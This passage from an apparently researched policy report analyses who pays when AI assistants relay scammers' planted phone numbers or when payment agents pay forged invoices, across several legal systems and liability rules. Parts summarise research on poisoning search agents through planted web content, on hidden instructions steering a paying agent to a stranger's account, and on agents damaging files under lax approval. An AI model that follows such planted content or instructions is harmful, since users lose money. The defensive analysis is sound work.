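Regulation E does not protect business accounts. In the invoice case, the firm's transfer comes under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the American states have adopted with few changes. The firm's own bank is seldom liable, because it sent the $48,000 where the firm told it to. The firm might have a better argument against the bank that received the money, because the payment order named the supplier but the account number belonged to someone else.

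A metal fabricator called Studco made that argument after a hacker broke into its steel supplier's email system. The message announcing the supplier's new bank contained many errors and warning signs, according to Quimbee's *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union*, but Studco did not question the change. It sent more than $550,000 to an account at a credit union in Virginia. The credit union's software had produced warnings that the name and account number did not match, but nobody there had looked at them.

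Studco won at trial and lost on appeal in March 2025. Hardy, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes, Requires Actual Knowledge*, explain that the appeals court rejected the trial judge's standard, which in effect made the credit union liable if it should have known of the fraud. Under Article 4A, the receiving bank may rely on the account number unless it actually knows that the name belongs to someone else, and it has no general duty to check. A bank that reads its own warnings can therefore become liable for a payment that it could have processed without liability if it had not read them (see Katten, *The More You Know Can Hurt You*).

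New rules from Nacha, the organisation that governs the US network for direct bank transfers, took effect during 2026. They require banks to have procedures for spotting payments obtained under false pretences. The rules might stop some payments on forged invoices, but they don't give the payer a right to a refund.

If the banks are not liable, the firm and its real supplier have to settle the loss between themselves. The supplier delivered the goods and has not received its money, so under the contract the firm still owes $48,000. American courts have softened this result in some cases by asking which business could best have prevented the fraud.

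The leading example is *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018). One car dealer had agreed to buy 20 Ford Explorers from another for about $736,000. A hacker got into the email account of the seller's manager and sent the buyer false payment instructions. The buyer wired the money to the hacker and collected the cars. The trial judge ordered the buyer to pay again, but the federal appeals court in Cincinnati sent the case back for a trial on whether each dealer had taken ordinary care. If both had been careless, they would share the loss in proportion to their fault.

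In practice, courts applying this test often make the buyer bear the loss. A Florida federal court made a truck dealer bear a $570,000 loss because the dealer could have phoned the seller to ask about the conflicting instructions. In *Thomas v. Corbyn Restaurant Development* (2025), a California appeals court later took the same approach to a $475,000 legal settlement. A fraudster had imitated the email address of the claimant's lawyer, and the defendants had to pay a second time because they had missed signs of the fraud.

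The firm in the invoice case may be able to share the loss with the supplier if the forged email came from the supplier's hacked account, especially if the supplier knew of the break-in and told nobody. If the scammer registered a similar address instead, the supplier probably did nothing wrong. The firm could blame the assistant for leaving out the signs of forgery, but a court would probably count those omissions against the firm, because the supplier had no control over how the firm reads its email.

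If a court puts 75% of the fault on the firm and 25% on the supplier, the firm still owes the supplier $36,000, on top of the $48,000 it has already sent to the scammer, and the supplier loses the other $12,000. This comparison of fault leaves out the assistant's deployer because it is not a party to the sale. The firm would have to claim its $36,000 from the deployer under their contract, which may well cap liability.

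### Mandatory refunds in the United Kingdom

Britain has gone furthest in making banks refund authorised payments. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most victims who send money to a fraudster by Faster Payments, the usual system for instant transfers, or by CHAPS, which mainly handles large ones. The requirement replaced a voluntary code (Regulation Tomorrow, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, 2026).

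The customer should get the money back within five working days, up to £85,000 per claim, according to Grant Thornton's *APP fraud reimbursement scheme impact on payments firms*. The firm that sent the payment and the firm that received it each bear half the cost. They can refuse a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, and they can deduct an excess of up to £100. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams maximum level of reimbursement* (2024) estimated that the £85,000 limit would cover 99.8% of cases in the policy's scope in full, but only 90% of the money lost, because a few victims lose very large sums.

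A British traveller in the airline case might transfer £1,400 to an impostor's account at another UK bank. If the traveller's bank deducts the full £100 excess, the traveller gets £1,300 back and the two banks pay £650 each. Calling a number that an assistant described as the airline's is very unlikely to count as gross negligence. Ignoring a specific warning from the bank, such as that the account belonged to a private individual, not an airline, would be more likely to count. British banks compare the payee's name with the name on the account before most transfers.

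A refund depends heavily on how the victim paid. The reimbursement scheme does not cover transfers to accounts abroad, cryptocurrency payments or card payments. A traveller who paid by credit card would rely on a different law, under which the card company shares the seller's liability for lies and broken promises about purchases costing between £100 and £30,000. The Payment Systems Regulator's July 2026 announcement, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, reports that firms reimbursed 97% for claims within the scheme, but 65% across all claims.

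In the invoice case, whether the firm gets its money back could depend on its size. The scheme protects consumers, small charities and "microenterprises", which have fewer than ten staff and low turnover or assets. A builder with six employees who sends £36,000 to a false supplier could recover £35,900. A builder with 40 employees has no right to a refund under the scheme, even if it received the same forged email and used the same assistant.

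The refund rule puts no duties on the assistant's deployer, which is not a payment firm, and gives the two banks no right to recover their £650 each from the deployer. A bank could try to take over the traveller's claim, but it would face the same arguments about duty, warnings and the terms the traveller accepted. It might be a stronger opponent than one traveller, since it can see how many of its customers paid the same impostor and could pursue many losses together. The deployer would have a fairly good counterargument, which is that one of the banks had opened an account for a thief.

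### The European Union's new payment rules

EU law still mostly limits refunds to unauthorised payments. A new Payment Services Regulation will widen the right to a refund, but it is not yet law. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none, but the European Parliament has yet to vote on that text (Berryman 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Victims are therefore unlikely to benefit before late 2028.

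The compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives consumers a narrow right to a refund. A consumer gets a full refund of an authorised payment if the scammer pretended to be the consumer's own bank or payment firm, using communication channels attributed to that firm. The consumer must promptly tell the firm and the police, and must not have been grossly negligent. In the introduction, the drafters accept that modern fraud has blurred the line between authorised and unauthorised payments, because a customer can consent on the basis of lies. But they thought refunding every deceived customer would cost payment firms too much and might make customers less careful.

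A traveller who pays a false airline gets nothing under this provision, because an airline is not the traveller's bank. The traveller would have a much better claim if the scammer had planted a false number for the bank, but the bank could still dispute it. Usually the fraudster makes the bank's real number appear on the victim's phone. A planted number never belonged to the bank, and the bank may argue that only a scammer and an assistant "attributed" it to the bank. The introduction extends the refund to copies of a bank's website or app, which suggests that a convincing imitation can be enough, but it does not mention invented phone lines.

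Both the traveller and the firm in the invoice case could use two other provisions, which are not limited to consumers or to scammers posing as banks. The first requires payment firms to check that the payee's name matches the account number, as banks have had to do for euro transfers since October 2025. If a bank fails to do this properly and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, it must refund the payer. If the bank shows a mismatch and the employee sends the payment anyway, the firm bears the $48,000 loss, because a bank that follows the account number it received has carried out the payment correctly. The second provision requires the receiving bank to send money back when the signs of fraud are "clear and incontrovertible". If it fails to do so, the payer does not bear the loss, and the receiving bank has to prove that it complied. This is a considerable improvement on the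 American rule in *Studco*, though "incontrovertible" is a hard standard to meet.

When negotiators reached a deal on the regulation in November 2025, the European Parliament's *Payment services deal* announced that an online platform would be liable to banks that had refunded victims if someone had told it about the fraudulent content and it had not removed it. But the articles on impersonation fraud and on platforms in the regulation's April 2026 text give banks no such right to repayment. They require banks to report fraudulent content to the services that host it. Very large platforms and search engines must set up direct channels for exchanging information with banks, warn users about new scams, and check that anyone advertising financial services has authorisation.

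Even the rule that the Parliament announced would have been hard to apply to an assistant. It concerned content that a platform could remove, so it would have applied more clearly to the forum where the scammer posted the number. Google's search engine, which includes its AI summaries, is large enough to have the duties to warn users and talk to banks. A separate assistant would have those duties only if the European Commission designated it as a very large search engine or platform. Those duties would not oblige Google to repay a bank for the traveller's loss.

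### Australia and Singapore

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework comes closer to covering search assistants. It requires banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams. Baker McKenzie expects most of these duties to start on 31 March 2027 (*Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released*, 2026). The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that each breach can carry a penalty of up to A$50 million and that victims can sue for damages.

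Unlike Britain's scheme, the framework generally makes a company pay only if it broke a duty. The government has proposed an exception for small losses. Victims who can verify a loss below A$3,000 would get an automatic refund without a full investigation. If that becomes law, a traveller who loses A$2,500 might not need to argue about the assistant's role.

The Australian Treasury's *Consulting on industry codes and rules to protect consumers from scams* (2025) listed social media, search engine and instant messaging services as the platforms to cover, so an AI summary in a search engine may well fall within the framework. However, the government's original plan referred to paid advertising on search engines, and a deployer could argue that this excludes an unpaid answer. A separate chatbot that searches the web is even harder to classify. The rules that the Federal Register of Legislation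 (2026) published on 31 August also include exceptions for digital platforms, and tests based on revenue and Australian users that presumably exempt smaller services.

The Australian Financial Complaints Authority will handle disputes against banks, telecommunications companies and platforms, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*. In the airline case, the traveller could therefore complain about the bank and the search engine together, and the authority could consider what each failed to do. It is less certain that the bank could refund the traveller first and then recover a share from the search engine.

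Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, covers much less. It applies to "unauthorised transactions arising from phishing scams", in the words of IMDA's *Shared Responsibility Framework for Phishing Scams* (2023), from the government's consultation on the plan. In a typical case, the victim follows a link to a fake website and enters banking details, which the scammer then uses. The bank pays if it failed in its duties, such as sending alerts about transactions. If the bank met its duties but the mobile operator did not, the operator pays. If both complied, the victim bears the loss.

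This framework doesn't cover the traveller who rings a planted number and approves a payment, or the firm that pays a forged invoice. It could cover someone who followed a planted link from the assistant to a fake website, if the scammer used the login they entered there. Even then the deployer would pay nothing, because only banks, certain payment providers and mobile operators have duties under it. Singapore deals with technology companies separately. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) mentions directives to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation scams, which is different from making them share victims' losses.

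### When an agent makes the payment

All these rules assume that a person approved the payment or that a thief made it. When the office agent pays the forged invoice by itself, the payment fits neither case well. The firm authorised the agent to pay suppliers, but nobody at the firm chose to pay this account.

At a banking conference in November 2026, panellists discussed how banks could check what customers had delegated to shopping agents. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. A month earlier, in PYMNTS's *Agentic Payments Are About to Break the Meaning of an Authorized Transaction* (2026), Troy Mann of FIS, which supplies technology to banks, had similarly said that banks need to know who gave an agent permission to spend and whether they can prove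 it.

Under existing American law, the firm rather than its bank would probably bear the $48,000 loss. Article 4A lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure, such as a login and a code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the bank can usually treat a payment order as the customer's even if the customer did not authorise it. There is an exception for an order from an outsider who did not get access through the customer's own people or systems, but the firm could hardly use it because it gave the agent its login.

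Regulation E raises a similar problem for consumers. A transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. Software is not a person, but a bank would argue that this strengthens its case, because the consumer simply used a tool to pay.

That argument is convincing when the scammer only planted false information. The agent was trying to pay the supplier, as asked, and used the wrong account. The argument is weaker when the scammer planted an instruction, such as hidden text directing the agent to send money to a stranger. The consumer never asked for that payment, and the scammer in effect controlled the consumer's software. This looks much more like theft with a stolen login, although no court seems to have decided the point.

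In Britain, a consumer whose AI agent pays a scammer might fall into a gap between two rules. Older legislation requires the bank to refund unauthorised payments, and a 2024 scheme requires it to refund many authorised ones. But the 2024 scheme applies when a fraudster deceives *a consumer* into paying. If the scammer deceived only the agent, the bank could argue that the consumer authorised the payment in advance and was not deceived. It would be perverse to protect people who pay a scammer themselves but not those whose software does it for them, and a sensible ombudsman might avoid that result by treating the agent as an extension of its user. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, is planning a framework for agents that covers identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic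 Finance* (2026). That framework would be a good place to close the gap.

The new EU regulation would at least help the payer with proof. If the firm denies authorising a payment, the bank has to prove that it did, and a correct login is not necessarily enough. A payment is unauthorised if a third party "initiated or modified" it without the user's consent. The firm could argue that the scammer modified its payment by supplying a new account number, and the bank would answer that the firm's own agent made the change. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the payer bears at most €50 unless they were fraudulent or grossly negligent. Giving an agent unrestricted access to an account might count as gross negligence, depending on what the bank's terms allow and how common such agents become.

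EU law also requires strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, which usually means the customer confirms the payment with two separate proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Merchants can charge a saved card without this step in some cases, such as subscriptions. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that a purchase an agent makes at the customer's request would not qualify for that exception under the Council's text. The customer might therefore still see the payee and the amount before the money leaves, but this helps only if the screen shows something they can recognise as wrong. An employee who has just read the agent's report of the supplier's "new" account will probably confirm the payment unless the bank displays a different payee's name.

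Companies that build payment systems for agents have concentrated on recording consent. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives an agent its own substitute for the card number so that the card company can recognise the agent's payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, uses digitally signed records of what the user asked for and approved. Such a record would be strong evidence if an agent bought two televisions instead of one. It is much less useful when a scammer has planted the payment details, because it can show that the user approved a payment to the supplier even though the account number belongs to a thief.

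The deployer of a paying agent may nevertheless be easier to hold liable than the deployer of an assistant that only answers questions. In the EU, a company that starts payments from a customer's account at another bank may be offering a "payment initiation service", which requires a licence. Under the Council's text, such a provider must compensate the bank for refunding an unauthorised payment for which the provider is liable. The text also has a separate liability rule for providers that supply an incorrect account number, which is very close to what happened to the $48,000. Whether the office agent counts as a payment initiation service depends on how it works. A deployer that connects to the bank in its own name is a likely candidate. A deployer that sells software for a firm to run inside its own online banking will say that the firm started the payment itself.

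## How liability changes what deployers spend on protection

Deployers can harden their assistants to keep planted details out of answers, but hardening measures cost money, slow the assistant down or make it withhold correct numbers along with false ones. A deployer that pays nothing when a user loses $1,800 has little reason beyond its reputation to take these measures. Liability can give it a reason, but only if it expects to pay a large enough share of its users' losses.

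### What the safeguards do and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is the directory of confirmed numbers that a traveller could propose in a product liability claim. A deployer could also let the assistant answer only from a company's own website. According to Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026), Lily Ray, a search specialist at the marketing agency Amsive, thinks AI Overviews should not appear at all for questions about business phone numbers. She reasons that a wrong answer can be dangerous and that Google has better sources in Google Maps and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about companies, people and places. Google would lose little by removing AI Overviews for these questions, but a smaller deployer would have to build a directory or pay for access to one.

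Restricting the assistant to companies' own websites would mean it could give numbers for fewer companies, though the loss is probably smaller than it seems. Most of the sources in Seer Interactive's test belonged to third parties, but many of the brands presumably publish a number on their own sites that the assistant could have found. It would mainly have to decline when a company hides its phone line or doesn't have one. Assistants rarely decline at present. They gave a number 99% of the time when Seer asked about airlines and telecoms companies.

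A looser rule is to ignore pages where anyone can post. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, using assistants that read many pages and write a report. They added about 13 words of promotion to one search result, without changing the real web page. When an assistant's search returned that result, 38–51% of the reports mentioned the promoted item. For one of the assistants, they then blocked eight sites with user-posted content and ran 176 questions, some about cancelling Amazon and Comcast subscriptions. The assistant retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its average quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

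That trade-off may be worse than it looks, as Zhang and colleagues warn that the score mostly measures how well the model writes, so it may not capture the loss of firsthand advice. Blocking forums also does nothing about the files that scammers put on hacked university websites.

A deployer could instead have a second model check each page before the assistant uses it. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would increase model calls by 7–11% if it covered only user-posted pages, and by 33–61% if it covered every page. They did not measure how many planted pages it would catch. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by slipping one unreliable page into real search results for each of 300 questions and checking whether the assistant's answer passed on the harm. A screening model caught 44% of the bad pages and roughly halved the failure rate. Reminding the assistant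 that some pages might be unreliable helped very little.

Cheaper automatic checks seem useless against planted text. Zhang and colleagues tried filters that look for unnatural language, but the planted text was more fluent than genuine posts, so the filters would have removed the genuine posts instead. Checking the finished report didn't help either, because a report with one planted recommendation looks like any other.

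Comparing more sources helps. When Dong and colleagues forced GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to search three times, it failed in 50% of tests, and with nine searches it failed in 37%. This may overstate the benefit, since the bad page appeared only in the first search. A scammer's number posted on hundreds of sites could appear in all nine searches, and each copy would seem to confirm the others.

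The choice of model mattered more than any of these safeguards. Failure rates ranged from 90.5% for GPT-4.1-mini in the simplest setup to 4.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could decide what to search for. Those models are from 2025 and newer ones are probably harder to fool, although Google's AI features were still giving out scammers' phone numbers in October 2026.

Other defences check web addresses. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (2025) describes one that also rewrites the retrieved text. It reduced the risk but removed about 10.7% of the available information. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found only 439 malicious domains among 125,555, with a large overlap between engines, so deployers could share the work of maintaining lists of bad sites. To catch planted phone numbers, a shared list would have to contain the numbers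 themselves, since they may appear on a respectable forum.

Fast takedown costs little per number, but it starts only after somebody has noticed the fraud, and assistants may keep using archived copies. In a statement to *WIRED* that Moneywise quotes, Google called its protections "highly effective at keeping scams out of AI Overviews". A general warning to users costs almost nothing but probably achieves almost nothing. Ray thinks Google's small notice that AI can make mistakes is insufficient.

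The obvious safeguard for an agent that pays invoices is to have a person approve each payment before any money leaves, but people stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging or mishandling files and found that weak human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear. Some reports involved both problems.

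Asking only about risky actions would avoid most of this fatigue, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found no product that does this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that requests should show whether the user can undo the action, with stronger warnings when they can't. A payment to an account the firm has never used is worth asking about because it is rare and hard to reverse. The request also has to cover the whole transaction. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that approving actions one at a time can hide their combined effect. An employee might approve "update supplier record" on Monday and "pay invoice" on Friday without either looking strange.

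### When a safeguard pays for itself

Suppose an assistant answers N questions about contact details in a year. A share p of the answers contains planted details, a share r of the users who receive those answers pays the scammer, and each of them loses L. A safeguard costs B a year and removes a share e of the planted answers. Society gains from it if

B < N × p × r × L × e

The deployer looks at its own costs. If it expects to bear only a share s of the losses, it gains from the safeguard only if

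B < s × N × p × r × L × e

In an invented example, an assistant gives 10 million answers and 1 in 10,000 contains a planted number, so 1,000 users receive one. If 5% of them pay an impostor $1,800 each, 50 people lose a total of $90,000. A safeguard that removes 90% of planted answers prevents $81,000 of losses. If it costs $40,000, it prevents about twice its cost in losses, but the deployer will buy it only if s, the deployer's share of the losses, is more than about 49%.

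The result depends heavily on p and r, and nobody has published good estimates of either. If planted numbers were ten times as common, the deployer would buy the same safeguard with s at just 5%.

In the airline case, s is probably very low. Suppose one victim in ten makes a claim, 30% of the claims succeed, and successful claimants recover 60% of their loss. Then s is 1.8%, and the deployer would spend no more than about $1,460 on a safeguard worth $81,000 to its users. Legal costs add to the incentive. Five claims that each cost $5,000 to defend would cost the deployer $25,000, far more than the compensation. Section 230 is so valuable to a deployer partly because an early dismissal also saves most of these legal costs.

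A deployer with a moderate s can still have reason to buy some protection, because it can buy safeguards separately. Suppose the $40,000 consists of $10,000 for a list of the most impersonated brands, which removes 50% of planted answers, and $30,000 for screening pages, which removes another 40%. If s is 30%, the list saves the deployer $13,500, so it buys the list. Screening would save it only $10,800, so it doesn't buy screening, even though screening would prevent $36,000 of loss.

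The invoice case has far fewer questions and much larger losses. If an office assistant handles 100,000 questions about supplier payments, 1 in 10,000 involves a forged email, and 30% of those lead to a payment of $48,000, three firms lose a total of $144,000, more than the travellers lose in 10 million phone-number questions. If each firm's contract caps the deployer's liability at $3,000, the deployer pays $9,000 and s is about 6%. Unlike travellers, firms can make up for this by paying more for an assistant that flags changed bank details, but they will do so only if they know about the risk and can tell which assistants handle it well.

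B should also include the cost to users when the safeguard withholds correct answers. If it wrongly refuses 1% of the 10 million questions and each refusal wastes 50 cents' worth of a user's time, that adds $50,000. The total cost is then $90,000, and the safeguard does more harm than good. Over-refusal is a serious objection to a blanket ban on giving phone numbers, but a much weaker one to a check that covers a few hundred brands.

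### The cheapest way to avoid the loss

Guido Calabresi, an American law professor, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should try to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. It can do this by placing the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to compare the cost of prevention with the cost of the accidents and choose the lower.

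Leaving users to check phone numbers themselves can cost more than the deployer's safeguard. Tom's Guide's *I almost got scammed by AI Overviews* tells readers to ignore phone numbers in AI Overviews and go to the company's own website, which takes "one extra click". But users don't know which number is false, so they would have to check every one. If a check takes ten seconds and people's time is worth $15 an hour, checking 10 million numbers costs about $417,000. That is more than ten times the price of the deployer's safeguard and more than four times what the scammers take.

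The comparison changes if users check only when someone on the phone asks for money. If one caller in twenty is asked, checking costs about $21,000, less than the deployer's $40,000. On these figures, Calabresi's test would place the loss on users. However, users already have an incentive to check because they bear most of these losses, and they still pay impostors. An incentive does little for people who haven't heard of the danger, while the deployer knows about it and can act once for all its users.

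The other two cases are easier. In the retailer case, the shop is clearly the cheapest cost avoider because it knows its own few phone numbers. In the invoice case, the deployer's check against old invoices and the firm's call to the supplier are both cheap, which is a good argument for dividing the loss if neither party took its precaution.

### Four liability rules

The table shows how the main rules apply to the $40,000 safeguard in the airline case, assuming that every victim files a claim and that a liable deployer pays in full.

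| Rule | Deployer pays without the safeguard | Deployer pays with it | Most it would spend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $90,000 | $9,000 | $81,000 |
| Negligence, if courts expect this safeguard | $81,000 | $0 | $81,000 |
| Negligence, if courts do not expect it | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Duty to act after notice, if the deployer acts promptly | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Immunity | $0 | $0 | $0 |

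(A careless deployer pays $81,000 rather than $90,000 because the safeguard would not have prevented the other $9,000.)

Strict liability and negligence give deployers the same incentive to screen forum posts, as long as judges know how much care to require. That is hard to know, because a judge would have to decide whether screening justifies 10% more model calls, using evidence that the deployer mostly controls. Under strict liability, the deployer makes that calculation itself.

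The economist Steven Shavell identified a further difference in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to consider doing the risky activity less often. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents too, so it considers how often to do the activity as well as how carefully. But victims who are always compensated have less reason to be careful or to avoid the activity.

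For an assistant, doing less means declining some questions. Spread over 10 million answers, the safeguard costs 0.4 cents per answer, and the losses it fails to prevent add 0.09 cents. A deployer that earns 0.45 cents per answer would keep giving out phone numbers under negligence, where it pays only for the safeguard, but stop under strict liability, where it also pays for the remaining losses. Stopping would be sensible for questions about a company with no phone line, since any number would be wrong. It would be a bad result if users valued the answers at 5 cents each, because the deployer would be weighing the whole loss against only the small part of the benefit it receives.

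Both rules can favour large companies. A deployer that handles 100,000 questions a year instead of 10 million would prevent only $810 of loss with the same $40,000 safeguard. Strict liability would cost it about $900 a year, which it could pay instead of buying the safeguard. A negligence rule would be much harder on it if courts treated Google's precautions as the minimum for every deployer. Courts can avoid this by taking a company's size into account, and a shared directory would lower the cost of protection for all deployers.

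If a deployer's duty begins with a complaint, the deployer has a reason to remove reported numbers but no reason to look for others. A scammer can replace a reported number in minutes. The duty also depends on the deployer reading its complaints, and the publishers in the Munich case could not assume that would happen.

Fault-based rules can also reward ignorance. A deployer that tests its assistant and finds 1,000 planted numbers creates evidence that it knew about the problem. The credit union in *Studco* would have done the same by reading its warnings. Strict liability avoids this because the deployer pays whether or not it knew, and saves money by finding out. A negligence rule can have nearly the same effect if courts treat failure to test as careless in itself.

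### Evidence from banks

British banks offer the best recent test of whether liability changes behaviour. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, compared the first year of mandatory refunds for deceived customers with 2023. The value of scams over Faster Payments was about 21% lower, a fall of £73 million a year.

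The rule applied to all payment firms at once, so Frontier had no unaffected group for comparison. But the firms facing the largest refunds for their size improved the most. For the first time, banks that held scammers' accounts had to pay half of each refund. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52–94%. The five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most, and some did not cut it at all. Firms with very bad figures have more room to improve and might have done so without the rule. Still, one such firm told Frontier that the refunds it expected to pay had led to a review by its chief executive, after which it introduced new detection models and holds on risky payments.

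Reputation seems to have had much less effect on spending. The regulator had also begun publishing each large bank's fraud and refund figures. Banks used these to compare themselves with competitors, but few said the figures drove their spending, and Frontier found no clear sign that customers left the worst performers. This suggests that bad publicity alone may not make deployers check phone numbers.

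Payment firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a modest net benefit of £17–29 million. Losses through international payments, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused that whole increase, and if scams that victims had not yet reported fell in line with the others, the net result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier thinks the true figure is probably positive because fraud would otherwise have grown. A rule about planted phone numbers could similarly lead scammers to plant links instead.

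Frontier's results suggest that, at least for the first year, it was too harsh to call the British scheme "an expensive refund mechanism, not a prevention system", as Silvija Krupena of RedCompass Labs, a payments consultancy, was quoted as doing in Payment Expert in February 2026. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) reports that refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest since the scheme began. Those refunds can relate to much older scams, so they do not show that fraud is rising again.

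Frontier also looked for signs that customers had become careless because they expected refunds, and found none. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution. But this is a weak test, because only 24% of consumers knew that the scheme existed. Customers could become less careful as more of them learn about it, though an excess like the British £100 would keep some of the incentive to be careful.

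Disputed withdrawals from cash machines offer an older comparison. In the United States, a bank generally had to refund the customer unless it could show that the customer was mistaken or lying. British banks could much more easily insist that their systems were secure and the customer was at fault. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore wrote in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that British banks nevertheless spent more on security and suffered more fraud. They attributed this to carelessness among bank staff, who knew nobody would take complaints seriously. The two banking systems differed in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than Frontier's figures. But it suggests that a company can spend a lot on security and still neglect the losses that other people bear.

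### Evidence from Meta

Unlike banks, which do not want scam payments, a platform that sells advertisements can profit from scams. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described internal documents in which Meta compared its revenue from scam advertisements with the penalties it might face, in an article that appears on The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion for scam advertisements, but it was earning $3.5 billion every six months from those that carried the most legal risk, such as advertisements falsely claiming to represent a brand or public figure. According to one document, this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators.

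According to the documents, Meta's leadership decided to act only when regulators were about to, and to focus on countries where it feared they soon would. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted advertisers could not take measures that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, about $135 million. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a selective view, that the 0.15% was not a hard limit and that the company had no policy of acting only when forced. He also said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

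A second Reuters article, from December 2025, suggests that Meta could have done more. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary.

This fits the model quite well, except that Meta would also lose revenue by removing a scam advertisement, so its expected penalties had to cover that loss as well as the cost of the safeguard. A deployer normally earns nothing from a scammer who posts on a forum, so a smaller s should be enough to change its behaviour. The deployer may also care about the impersonated business. In 2022 Meta told its staff to focus on fraudsters who posed as celebrities and major brands, partly because those scams upset advertisers. An airline that spends heavily on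 Google advertisements may be able to get travellers more protection than their own claims would.

Britain's refund rule does not cover the technology and telecoms companies where many scams begin. The Payment Systems Regulator has asked these companies to help prevent fraud and plans to publish figures at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* notes that Britain will not enforce its rules on fraudulent advertising until at least 2027. Banks therefore have a strong reason to stop a payment to a scammer posing as an airline, but the company whose assistant gave out the scammer's number still has almost none.

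### Contracts, insurance and public enforcement

Contracts often change who ultimately pays after a court assigns liability. In an indemnity, one company promises to cover another's liability. If a shop would otherwise bear 60% of its customers' losses and its chatbot supplier agrees to indemnify it in full, the supplier bears that 60% instead.

Making the supplier cover losses is useful if the supplier decides what the chatbot reads, but harmful if the shop decides, because the shop could then feed in unscreened reviews and leave the supplier to pay for the results. A sensible contract would make the supplier pay for faults in the software and the shop pay for the material it adds. The indemnities that large model developers advertise mainly cover copyright claims, so they would not help with a planted refund number. A developer's standard terms may even require the deployer to cover claims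 about the deployer's own product.

Insurance usually weakens the incentive. If a deployer with an s of 60% has a policy that pays 80% of each claim, its own share drops to 12%, and it would spend less than $10,000 on the safeguard. An insurer can restore the incentive by charging less for assistants that use a verified directory, or by refusing to cover those that don't. But many insurers would rather avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies mostly cover injury and property damage, so they usually wouldn't have covered the traveller's $1,800 anyway, and exclusions in professional liability policies would matter more.

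An exclusion puts the whole 60% back on the deployer, which is good for prevention if the deployer can pay. A start-up with few assets may go bankrupt, and then neither the insurer nor anyone else compensates the victims. The firm in the invoice case may have its own insurance against payment fraud, but such policies often have low limits for losses caused by deceived employees, and some require the firm to have confirmed new bank details by phone.

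Regulators can restore the incentive that is lost when victims never claim. If only one loss in twenty leads to a payment, ordinary damages give a deployer a twentieth of the right incentive, and to correct this a court would have to award twenty times the loss. A public penalty can also correct it, without waiting for individual victims to claim. At that rate (s = 5%), the $40,000 safeguard saves the deployer about $4,000 in damages. If it also removes a 5% chance of a $1 million penalty, it saves another $50,000 on average and becomes worth buying.

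American states have become much more willing to sue AI companies. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that at least eight are suing OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. The states allege, among other things, that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI misled people about its safety testing. The reported complaints do not include planted phone numbers. The possible sums are large enough to affect any company's budget, since Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on its platforms.

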